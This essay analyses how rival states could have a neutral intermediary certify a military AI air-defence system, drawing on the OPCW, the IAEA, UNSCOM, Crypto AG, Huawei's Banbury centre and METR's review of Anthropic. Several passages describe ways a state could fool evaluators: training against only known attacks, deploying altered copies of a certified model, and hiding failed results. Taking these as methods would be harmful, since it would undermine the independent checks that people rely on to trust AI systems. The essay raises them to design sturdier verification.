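When the OPCW sends samples away for analysis, it must use at least two approved laboratories, such as Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory. To stay approved, laboratories take regular proficiency tests, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a student conference, explains. In these tests, they have to identify the relevant chemicals in samples with unknown contents. A similar test for laboratories that evaluate AI could check whether they find a fault planted in a model.

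Using two laboratories protects B against a dishonest one. Suppose each laboratory independently has a 5% chance of hiding a failure. If A needs a pass from both to get its certificate, the chance that both hide the failure is 0.05², or 0.25%.

But the second laboratory increases the risk of a leak for A. If each also has a 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. This is a smaller problem for chemical inspectors because each laboratory receives only a small sample, whereas two AI laboratories would each need to run version 4.2. The real chances are unknown and might not be independent, since the same government could put pressure on both laboratories, but adding a second one would still increase the risk.

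#### Inspections that nobody has requested

OPCW members can also demand a challenge inspection, which lets inspectors investigate a suspected violation almost anywhere in another member state, including at a military base. The organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The accused state can use managed access, and can keep the team outside the site for up to 108 hours after it arrives in the country.

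No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Requesting one would mean publicly accusing another government of cheating, and the accuser would look foolish if inspectors found nothing. It might also face a challenge in return. Challenge inspections may still deter some cheating, but B should not count on being able to use a similar right in a crisis. It would do better to ask for random checks on dates chosen by the intermediary, so that nobody would have to accuse A.

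The notice periods would also need to be much shorter. Four and a half days might not be enough to clean up a chemical plant, but A could replace a piece of software in minutes.

### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

The rules described so far are not much use if a government can get its own agents into the inspection team. The best-known case of this is UNSCOM, which the UN Security Council set up in 1991 to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had little staff or equipment of its own, so it relied on governments to lend it inspectors and supply intelligence.

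In January 1999, American officials told newspapers that US spies had worked under cover on UNSCOM's teams. According to reports that March, US intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the commission's monitoring system and used it to eavesdrop on Iraq's military for about three years. UNSCOM's leaders reportedly did not know about this, although the commission had done its own eavesdropping to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons.

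The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. The targets included facilities of Saddam Hussein's security services, and some analysts argued that the two countries had chosen them partly with information from the inspections. UNSCOM never returned, and a year later the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments.

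This confirms that A's fear of infiltration is reasonable. Paying inspectors directly helps, but it does not remove the risk from borrowed equipment. An organisation that tested military AI would probably need advanced chips and testing software, much of it from American or Chinese companies. If A or B were one of those countries, the other would suspect that the equipment could secretly send data back to its rival. The intermediary would have to let both sides inspect the equipment first, then prevent either from tampering with it.

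### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran's dispute with the IAEA shows that suspicion alone can do similar damage. Iran's safeguards agreement includes the usual requirement that the agency protect confidential information. But in June 2025, Iranian media alleged that the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed.

On June 12, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. Iranian officials accused Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, of helping to justify the attack. Grossi rejected the accusation and said inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon.

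There is no public proof that the agency passed on the names. Israel had other ways to get them, since its spies had stolen a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents in 2018. Grossi said in June 2025 that Iran had obtained secret agency documents, so information had apparently leaked to that side too. An inspected state can learn from such files what the inspectors suspect and where they plan to look next.

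On July 2, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the remaining inspectors left two days later. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November, after the board demanded more information about Iran's uranium. By January 2026, inspectors had returned to sites that had escaped the bombing, but not to the three the United States had bombed.

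A state that has something to hide can make the same accusations as one whose secrets have leaked. If A expected version 4.3 to fail, it could accuse the intermediary of spying and expel its inspectors. B would then lose its source of information when it most needed one. As a precaution, every certificate could have an expiry date, so that B would not have to rely on an old "pass" after the inspectors had left.

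### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is that ordinary safeguards keep civil material out of weapons, while A's intermediary would have to examine a weapon. Under INFCIRC/153, safeguards stop applying to nuclear material while it is in a permitted military use, such as fuelling a submarine. The state and the IAEA agree on when this will happen and what the state will report, but the agreement must not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

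The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came closer to inspecting weapons in the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, when it worked with Russia and the United States on ways to check material from nuclear weapons without seeing its secret details. The OPCW has inspected real weapons, but only to confirm that their owners destroyed them. A state has less reason to keep secrets about a weapon it is about to destroy than about one it plans to use.

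Another problem is that software can be copied. Accounting works for plutonium because when 5 kg leaves a plant, the plant has 5 kg less. But A could give the intermediary version 4.2, keep an identical copy, then alter and deploy that copy, and no account would show anything missing. Uranium dust can also stay on a wall long after a state has removed its machines, whereas deleted software may leave no trace outside the computers that ran it. So the IAEA's seals and surprise visits might help protect a particular computer, but its accounting would not reveal what software A was using elsewhere.

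The agency also adopts new inspection methods slowly. At sites a state has declared under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can use a new technique only after the agency has shown that it works, obtained the board's agreement and consulted the state. Rosenthal and colleagues report that several governments, including Algeria and Egypt, wanted a stronger rule requiring each state's consent. They feared unfamiliar techniques, and Slovakia worried that new equipment might damage health or property.

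That caution would be dangerous in AI testing. If A knew exactly which attacks the intermediary was allowed to try, it could train its software to resist only those. A and B would have to approve types of attack, such as false radio signals, in advance and let the intermediary devise the specific attacks. A would still want some limit, because a skilled attack might show the intermediary a weakness that A itself had not known about.

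The states most likely to seek certificates for military AI have the least experience of compulsory nuclear inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires comprehensive safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons, so the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France choose which civil sites to offer to the IAEA. All five have accepted compulsory inspections by the OPCW. This is better evidence that powerful states will let outsiders onto military sites, but only for a type of weapon they have agreed to give up.

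The nuclear system provides for requests similar to the one A would make. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can invite the agency to check a particular place, and the agency must make every reasonable effort to do so.

### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

Politicians and AI companies have often suggested an international agency modelled on the IAEA. OpenAI's leaders proposed one for superintelligence in May 2023, and the following month UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he favoured the idea of an AI agency.

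Belfield (2024) develops the proposal in more detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. National regulators would oversee companies that train the largest AI models, and an International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the national systems. The agency would start by testing advanced models and could later audit data centres. To encourage states to join, exporters of the most advanced chips would refuse to sell them to any state whose regulation the agency had not certified.

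This agency would certify that a state regulates its companies properly, but B wants to know whether one weapon makes a particular mistake. Belfield focuses mainly on training runs that use enormous amounts of computing power. The software that labels aircraft for A might need only a tiny fraction of that, and would probably fall below any threshold. Belfield also accepts that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if developers could make powerful models with less computing power or spread the training across many places.

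Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give military systems more attention in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They include military limits among the rules that states might want to verify, and argue that much of the work is the same whatever the rule, because an inspector has to establish which model, data and code a state used and then run the agreed tests on them. A's intermediary would have to do the same. But they study only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and much of the technology they describe does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

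Some of their suggestions need no new technology. An agency could interview staff privately or offer a safe channel for whistleblowers. For the air-defence system, it could ask A's test engineers separately whether anyone had discarded bad results. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well this would work, since it depends on how loyal the staff are and how well they lie. These methods would probably work less well for a weapon than for a company's chatbot, because engineers who spoke too freely could go to prison for revealing military secrets.

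#### Whether an existing organisation could do it

No existing international body has the mandate, the trusted staff and the expertise to certify military AI.

| Body | Mandate | Experience with military secrets | Ability to test AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA | Nuclear material and activities | Strict confidentiality rules, but little work on weapons | Limited |
| OPCW | Chemical weapons | Regular inspections of military sites | Limited |
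| UN Office for Disarmament Affairs | Support for disarmament talks | Does not inspect weapons as part of its normal work | Limited |
| National AI safety institutes | Mostly research and tests of companies' models | Some staff have clearances from their own governments | Strong |

The national institutes have the best engineers for the job, and Belfield would build the international agency partly from their network. But the institutes belong to governments, and when Belfield wrote, the network consisted of the United States and its partners, while China had promised to set up an institute of its own. An American security clearance would make an examiner less acceptable to China.

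The IAEA or OPCW could hire AI engineers, but its member states would first have to agree to expand its mandate. A and B might prefer to keep their dispute out of a body with well over 100 members. Some of those members might also fear that a quarrel over military AI would disrupt nuclear or chemical inspections, which are already fragile.

A new agency with worldwide membership could take years or decades to build, as Belfield accepts. A and B could move faster by setting up a small commission to examine a single system. The commission would answer only to the two states, and it could borrow the OPCW's rules on what inspectors may record and the IAEA's practice of leaving sensitive files under seal at the site. It would still have to find engineers both states trusted.

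## Using a neutral state's laboratory

A and B could look for those engineers in a neutral country whose laboratories already do this sort of work. Such a laboratory would already have a building, equipment and police protection. But the country's government might own the laboratory and could certainly put pressure on it, so A and B would have to judge the country as well as the engineers.

### What neutrality would have to mean

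In international law, neutrality mostly concerns a state's conduct during wars between other states. A neutral state must not join the fighting or let either side fight from its territory. Those duties do not stop it from showing a test report to a friendly intelligence service in peacetime, so A and B would need to ask it for commitments beyond neutrality.

| Requirement | Why it matters | What would count against a country |
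| --- | --- | --- |
| No alliance with A or B | An ally of A might hide a failure, and an ally of B might pass on A's weaknesses | A defence treaty, shared bases or regular exchanges of intelligence |
| No stake in the result | The laboratory should lose nothing by reporting either verdict | Buying weapons from A, imposing sanctions on B, or having airliners of its own near A's border |
| Technical competence | Its engineers must spot faked recordings and devise their own attacks | Needing A's or B's companies to run the test |
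| Resistance to espionage and pressure | Both rivals' spies will want the files | Weak counter-intelligence, or an economy that A or B could squeeze |

It is hard for a country to be both impartial and able to do the test. A country with excellent AI engineers has probably bought its chips from American companies and trained some of its researchers in the United States or China. One without such ties might be impartial but lack the ability to do the test.

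### The Spiez laboratory and the Salisbury poisoning

In 2018, Britain and Russia quarreled over the work of the Spiez Laboratory in neutral Switzerland. That March, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, and blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Britain then asked the OPCW to check the identification.

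OPCW inspectors collected their own samples and sent them to four designated laboratories. According to McLeish's *The Skripal case*, Russia asked for the laboratories' names and the OPCW refused. On April 12 the OPCW reported that the results confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, but it did not say who had made it. The full report went to Britain and, at Britain's request, to every other member state, including Russia, according to the OPCW's *Incident in Salisbury UK* (2018).

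Two days later, Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov named Spiez as one of the laboratories and claimed to quote its confidential findings. He said the samples contained traces of BZ, an incapacitating drug that NATO armies had once stocked, and of a chemical used to make it. He also acknowledged that the laboratory had found a Novichok agent. TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts’ conclusions on Salisbury case omitted* quotes him asking why the OPCW had left the Swiss findings out of its report.

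Spiez's spokesman, Andreas Bucher, said the laboratory could not confirm or deny Lavrov's account because it had a confidentiality contract with the OPCW. Only the OPCW could confirm the account, he said, according to *Novichok between opinion and fact*, a post on the chemical weapons blog The Trench.

The laboratory did point journalists to an earlier newspaper interview. Swissinfo's *Swiss lab stays silent on Lavrov poison claims* reports that in the interview the laboratory's head of chemistry said he had "no doubt whatsoever" that the British had identified the poison correctly. This was an awkward defence, because a senior scientist at a supposedly impartial laboratory had publicly endorsed one side's answer.

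On April 18, in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), Ahmet Üzümcü explained to member states that the precursor came from a control sample, like those the IAEA uses. The OPCW's own laboratory had added the precursor, which had nothing to do with Salisbury, and two of the designated laboratories had found it, as expected.

Switzerland's representative still would not confirm that Spiez had taken part, but said in *Statement by Nadine Olivieri Lozano Deputy Permanent Representative of Switzerland* (Olivieri Lozano, 2018) that a Spiez report would not have contained the sort of language Lavrov claimed to be quoting.

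Üzümcü's explanation is convincing, since control samples are routine and Lavrov produced no document. It also makes the supposed scandal evidence of good work, because a careless laboratory would have missed the precursor.

How Lavrov got his information remains unclear. Üzümcü said the control result was in the OPCW's report, so Russia could have read about it there without spying. The laboratory's name should have been harder to discover, since the OPCW keeps laboratories anonymous by withholding their own reports from member states. But The Trench argues that the Swiss foreign ministry had nearly revealed it in March by saying it was awaiting the results of investigations before drawing conclusions.

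#### The hackers in The Hague

That October, the Dutch government revealed that it had caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to hack the OPCW from a rental car full of Wi-Fi equipment parked beside its headquarters. Dutch military intelligence had stopped them on April 13, the day before Lavrov's speech. A Dutch general, Onno Eichelsheim, said the officers had planned to go on to Spiez (The Moscow Times, 2018).

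American prosecutors made the same allegation in an indictment, summarised in the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*. Russia denied the accusations, and no court has tried them. Dutch officials said it was unclear whether the operation was connected with Salisbury, according to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'*. The OPCW was also investigating a suspected chemical attack in Syria at the time. The men never reached Spiez, so this trip cannot explain what Lavrov knew, but DutchNews.nl (2018) reports that the laboratory had fended off an earlier attempt to steal data.

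The indictment also alleges that in 2016 two of the men broke into the Wi-Fi of a hotel in Lausanne, Switzerland, that was hosting an anti-doping conference. They got into a Canadian official's laptop, and their colleagues used the stolen password to enter the network of the official's organisation in Canada. The group later published medical records stolen from anti-doping bodies, including some it had altered. A laboratory testing A's system could therefore secure its own network well and still have its files stolen through an engineer's laptop at a conference.

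#### Protecting a laboratory from selective quotation

If A's intermediary hid A's system among decoys, the results for a decoy could cause the same trouble. Suppose one decoy labels 30 of 300 airliners as hostile. If someone leaked that page of the results and said it described version 4.2, B's public would have good reason to be alarmed, and the laboratory could not correct the claim without breaking its promise to say nothing.

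The certificate could at least state from the start that the tests included decoys. A and B could also authorise one person to correct false reports within hours. The OPCW took four days, which would be too long if A's crews were already watching B's aircraft on radar.

If the laboratory corrected only the false claims in a leak, its silence would confirm the true ones. It would have to give the same public answer to every leak, perhaps by repeating the text of the certificate, and discuss the details with A and B in private. Even in private, it might have to reveal which system was the decoy, as Üzümcü had to reveal the contents of his control sample. If so, it would have to build a new decoy for the next test.

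The laboratory could also give both states a digital fingerprint of its full report before announcing the verdict. If a forged version appeared later, an arbitrator with access to the original could confirm that the forgery did not match.

Stopping the laboratory's government from taking sides would be harder. In the same statement that defended the impartiality of the OPCW's laboratories, Olivieri Lozano said that Russia had "legitimate questions to answer" and expressed full confidence in the British investigation. There is no sign that this affected the analysis at the Swiss government's laboratory in Spiez, but it made the laboratory easier to accuse of bias. A and B could ask the neutral government to promise not to comment on their disputes while a certificate was in force, but a democracy might find that promise hard to keep.

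### Crypto AG: a neutral company with secret owners

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made cipher machines and sold them to governments. American intelligence worked with its owner from the 1950s. In 1970, American and West German intelligence secretly took over the company, and it exported machines with encryption weak enough for them to break. The German side left in 1993.

After journalists exposed the operation in February 2020, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, known by its German initials GPDel, investigated. It published its findings in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about the operation since the autumn of 1993. It kept the secret and began learning to read the weakened messages itself, which it later did with American consent. The committee concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto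 AG did.

Most of those authorities did not know about it. Federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but could not establish who owned it. The intelligence service kept what it knew from political leaders, and no defence minister learned about the arrangement until 2019. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates parts of the findings, only the service's head and at most two other employees knew. If B had asked a Swiss defence minister in 2005 whether foreign spies controlled the company, the minister could have honestly said no.

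Legal scholars and political scientists disagree about whether Switzerland broke its neutrality. Swissinfo reports that Oliver Diggelmann, a lawyer in Zurich, sees a clear violation, while the political scientist Laurent Goetschel thinks the question matters only if the authorities knew. The legal answer would make little difference to B, because its messages would have been exposed either way.

The committee noted that companies in Switzerland benefit abroad from its neutral image, which makes them attractive cover for foreign spies. It also found that Swiss law still allowed a foreign intelligence service to use a Swiss company to spy on other countries if it worked with Swiss intelligence. A and B would want the neutral state to exclude their laboratory from any such law, in a treaty that its intelligence service could not quietly ignore.

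The case gives A and B another reason to inspect any testing equipment themselves. The committee believes Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss government, whose experts could examine the devices and influence their design. That protection was incomplete, since the Swiss broadcaster SRF later reported that a second company, Omnisec, had sold insecure equipment to Swiss federal agencies, including the intelligence services.

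Crypto AG sold machines and did not certify anything, so the comparison is loose. But its customers relied, as A and B would, on a sealed box from a country with no apparent reason to cheat them.

### Letting each side choose its own neutrals

If A and B could not agree on one neutral country, each could choose its own. The two sides in the Korean War did this in the 1953 armistice, which set up a four-member Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. The American-led United Nations Command chose Sweden and Switzerland. North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, both in the Soviet bloc, which qualified because the armistice defined a neutral country as one whose forces had not fought in Korea.

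The commission had to check that neither side strengthened its forces. Each side could replace a worn-out aircraft or gun only with one of the same type, and had to bring the replacement in through one of five agreed ports of entry. Mixed teams of inspectors watched the ports, and mobile teams could investigate suspected violations elsewhere.

The commission worked badly, often splitting two against two over whether and how to investigate. The United Nations Command complained that North Korea was bringing in new aircraft while the Polish and Czechoslovak members obstructed inspections. South Korea accused those members of spying. In June 1956 the command ended inspections in the South, and the teams withdrew to the truce line. A year later the command announced that it would no longer observe the ban on new weapons, and American nuclear weapons arrived in South Korea in 1958.

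In Korea, a tied vote usually helped the side under suspicion, because it meant nobody investigated. A and B could reverse this by requiring three of the four votes for a pass. A could then get its certificate only if at least one of B's nominees agreed, which would give B good reason to trust the result.

But B's nominees could refuse to sign whatever the evidence, and A would have shown them its secrets and gained nothing. If all four members voted for the side that chose them, the voting rule would decide the result, not the test. A fifth member could break ties, but A and B would then have to agree on a single neutral after all, and both would try to threaten or bribe that member.

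This arrangement would work well for a claim that examiners could settle without seeing much, such as whether the short piece of code at the launcher's checkpoint blocks commands from the AI. It would be a poor choice for a performance test, because two countries friendly to B would see how version 4.2 fails.

A neutral state's allegiances can also change. After communist rule ended in eastern Europe, North Korea forced out the Czech delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995. Swiss and Swedish officers still serve at the Korean truce line, but Sweden joined NATO in 2024. A and B would need a rule for replacing a neutral that changed sides during the life of the weapon.

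### Switzerland and Singapore in 2026

If A and B were the United States and China, Switzerland and Singapore would be two of the more obvious places to look.

#### Switzerland

Switzerland belongs to no military alliance. On September 27, 2026, 70.1% of its voters and every canton rejected a proposal to make its neutrality stricter, according to Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026). The Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* explains that the proposal would have banned cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be. It would also have banned most sanctions on countries at war, apart from those of the United Nations.

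After the vote, Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis said that Switzerland would remain neutral and would keep deciding on sanctions case by case, as Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reports. The vote therefore left the law unchanged, and Switzerland could still impose sanctions on A or B while its laboratory was testing for them.

A neutral certifier is useful only if both rivals accept it as neutral, and a rival might refuse to, fairly or not. Switzerland adopted most of the European Union's sanctions after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. When it offered that summer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, Russia refused on the grounds that Switzerland was no longer neutral. Supporters of the initiative made a similar complaint, that the country had moved too close to the EU and NATO, according to Euronews' *How neutral should Switzerland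 be?* (2026).

Switzerland has the engineers to staff such a laboratory. *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword* (Zhang, 2026) describes a technology hub with a high density of AI researchers in industry, and in 2025 Swiss universities released a large language model, Apertus. However, they trained it on American chips, whose supply depends on Washington. In January 2025, the Biden administration left Switzerland off its list of close partners that could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, but a Swiss laboratory preparing to fail an American system would know that Washington could limit its supply of chips.

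Military purchases also create dependence. Switzerland signed a contract for American F-35 fighters in 2022 and will need American parts and software for as long as it flies them. Ibrahim (2026) asks in *Caught between the US and China, can Switzerland stay neutral* whether neutrality is still possible for a country that relies on both powers for its digital technology. For certifying military AI, reliance on the United States looks like the bigger problem.

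#### Singapore

Singapore is not a neutral state in the Swiss sense. It has no defence treaty with the United States, but it lets American forces use its air and naval bases under an agreement that runs until 2035. It also holds military exercises with China. Beijing might accept Singapore as a meeting place but still object to it judging an American weapon.

Singapore's advantage is that both American and Chinese AI companies work there. Ang (2026), in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have opened laboratories in the country and that Tencent has increased its investment. A Singaporean laboratory could recruit engineers who know both countries' methods. But OpenAI alone has committed 300 million Singapore dollars (about $234 million) to the local AI industry, so an unwelcome verdict could cost Singapore investment.

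Both powers have recently shown how much influence they can exert in Singapore. The AI company Manus moved its headquarters there from China in 2025 and sold itself to Meta that December for $2 billion. In April 2026 Beijing ordered the two companies to undo the deal because Manus still had operations in China. An engineer with colleagues or family in China might wonder whether Beijing would treat a Singaporean testing laboratory any differently. Ang also quotes an executive who says that some of his Chinese customers' researchers cannot leave China without telling the government.

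In June, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos model. Access returned on July 1, but a laboratory using such a model to devise attacks on A's system would have had to stop in the middle of a test. It could avoid this by running a model on its own computers, though B might suspect the model's developer of hiding something in it.

Neither country meets all four requirements for a test between the United States and China, and it is hard to think of one that does. The answer could be different for other rivals. India and Pakistan, for example, have much less influence over Swiss technology, so either might more readily believe a Swiss verdict on the other's system.

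### Hosting a test without vouching for the result

A country can host a testing facility without certifying the results itself. The Netherlands hosts the OPCW and Austria hosts the IAEA, but neither government issues the inspectors' findings. Russia has remained in the OPCW even though the Netherlands belongs to NATO, so rivals seem to tolerate a host that they would never accept as a certifier.

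| | Hosting | Vouching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main tasks | Supply premises, power, visas and guards | Examine the evidence and sign the verdict |
| Access to A's secrets | None, if the building is secure | Whatever the test requires |
| AI expertise | Little | A great deal |
| How it could cheat | Bug the building, bar an examiner or cut the power | Hide a failure, invent one or leak the results |

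Switzerland's experience is mostly in hosting. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reports that the country will hold an international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. A and B could conveniently discuss a certificate there, but hosting the summit will not show whether a Swiss laboratory could withstand pressure over a verdict.

A host still needs good counter-intelligence. When the hacking attempt became public, the OPCW (2018) noted that the Netherlands was responsible for protecting its headquarters. The Dutch stopped the attempt, but the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted* acknowledges support from British intelligence, and Britain was then one of the two sides in the Salisbury dispute. A small country guarding A's files might similarly depend on warnings from A or B. The two states would have to agree beforehand on whose help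 the host could accept, and tell each other when it did.

A and B could also limit what the host can do. Its officials would need permission from both states to enter the building, and each state could keep its own guards and cameras at the door. The two states could even jointly check every computer inside, leaving the host little to do except keep intruders out.

Providing the laboratory would suit Switzerland or Singapore better than running the test. Their governments would not have to defend a finding they could not discuss, and neither rival would gain much by threatening them over the result. The rivals would still need somebody else to examine the system and sign the certificate.

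## Using an independent auditor

A and B could hire private auditors to do that job. Some companies already let outsiders examine secret code or AI models and report to people who are not allowed to see them. None of the audits below covered a weapon, but in each one the audited company controlled the evidence, as A would.

### The Huawei centre in Britain

British phone companies began installing equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in the 2000s. The government worried that China could use it to spy on Britain or shut down British networks. Huawei wanted to keep selling in Britain without publishing its source code, the readable instructions that its programmers write. In 2010 the two sides agreed to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, where engineers could search the code for weaknesses.

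Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, who needed high-level British security clearances. In 2013 a parliamentary committee complained that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded by creating an Oversight Board, led by a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Huawei and the phone companies also had seats. The board hired accountants to check whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. In 2020 the accountants had no major concerns, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

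The HCSEC Oversight Board reported every year to Britain's National Security Adviser. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), it advised that the risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". It offered only "limited assurance" in its 2018 annual report, and again in 2019 and 2020.

Poor engineering caused the defects in Huawei's software. In 2019 the board ruled out interference by the Chinese state as the cause, Li and Soo report. Software for one mobile phone base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions, so an engineer could fix a flaw in one copy and leave it in the others. Huawei also relied on software from other companies that it did not control well enough, and Capacity Media reports that support for some of it was due to end in 2020.

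#### Matching the source code to the product

The board's other main concern in 2018, which is more relevant to A and B, was that the centre could not show that British networks were running the code it had read.

A program called a compiler translates source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. An auditor can compile the reviewed code and compare the result with the installed binary. If the two files are identical and the compiler translates accurately, the installed binary carries out the instructions in the reviewed code.

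But two binaries built honestly from the same source code often differ. The compiler may have recorded the time or a folder name, or the company may have used a slightly different version of the compiler. An auditor cannot easily tell such harmless differences from a hidden function. Engineers avoid the problem with a repeatable build, which fixes the tools and settings so that the same source code always produces the same binary.

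Huawei's builds were not repeatable. Commsrisk reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, wanted Huawei to fix this so that the Banbury engineers could check every version of every product deployed in the country. Until Huawei did so, it could not prove that it had supplied the right code, even if it had.

The same check would work for the short program at A's launcher checkpoint, but not for the AI that labels aircraft, because nobody writes its trained parameters as source code and repeating the training may give a different model. For that AI, the auditor would have to test the parameter file itself and record its digital fingerprint.

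#### How far the Huawei case carries over

Findings from Huawei's own centre led to years of bad verdicts on Huawei. This is good evidence that an auditor can work honestly for the company it examines if somebody else supervises it closely. The supervising board had less success getting the faults fixed. In its 2020 report, it stressed that it had no direct say over Huawei's wider strategy or its business outside Britain. According to Total Telecom, the board acknowledged in a later report "considerable progress" in some areas but "no overall improvement" in software quality over three years.

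The precedent has a weakness because the supervisor, GCHQ, was not neutral. GCHQ spies on other countries, and might have been able to exploit a flaw found in Huawei's British equipment wherever the same equipment was used. Huawei accepted that risk because it wanted British customers. A is not trying to sell B anything, and would be very unlikely to let B's intelligence service supervise the people who read A's air-defence code.

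A third country, the United States, eventually undermined the arrangement. In May 2020 it tightened export controls to cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. British officials decided they could no longer be confident in the equipment Huawei would build with replacement parts. That July the British government told phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. A certificate for A's system could lapse in the same way if A had to change suppliers.

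### Reading source code in a controlled room

Microsoft lets governments check its code without an intermediary. It began offering them access to Windows source code in 2003, and Russia and China both joined that year. It later opened Transparency Centers in several places, including Brussels and Beijing, where a government's experts can read and analyse the code but not take a copy away.

A government suspicious of Windows can send its own people to inspect it, so it doesn't need to trust an auditor. Microsoft can tolerate this because it sells Windows to everyone and mainly wants to stop others from copying it. The inspectors may still remember a weakness they could exploit later. That would be the main danger if state A opened its military AI system to a rival, so A could let only an intermediary inspect it.

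Reading code also has limits. Windows has roughly 50 million lines of code, so an expert who read 1,000 lines an hour would need about 25 years of full-time work to read it all. Reviewers therefore have to choose which parts to read. Reading a neural network would reveal even less, so the examiner would have to run it.

Even when a company is willing to have its code checked, a government may not be interested. Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, opened similar rooms and offered to let a trusted third party verify its products. The United States still banned sales of the software in 2024 because it concluded that no safeguard short of a ban would be enough. B might likewise decide that no third-party check of A's systems would be enough.

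### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies have recently given unusually deep access to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models. Between August and October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

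METR's review of Anthropic took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR neither requested nor received access to those models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR therefore checked Anthropic's records more than its systems.

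Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

The main evidence they could publish was a combined score from many benchmarks, which had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The rest of their case depended heavily on material that the public cannot see. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers go faster.

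METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It did both, and published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld evidence included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the research down.

In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's British office, refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the evidence but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it privately to a committee.

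A could not offer B that compromise, because B is the reader from whom A wants to hide the evidence. Anthropic says it is protecting its secrets from rival developers, and the committee is not a rival developer.

### What a verdict tells a reader who cannot see the evidence

METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, so readers can be fairly confident that "about twice as fast" is METR's own view. They also know what sort of evidence METR saw, but they cannot tell how strong it was or whether another competent group would have read it the same way. METR warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous.

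Readers who see only the public evidence can't judge whether the redacted material strengthens the case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, since METR found the redacted material more informative, but more informative evidence could also point to a lower figure.

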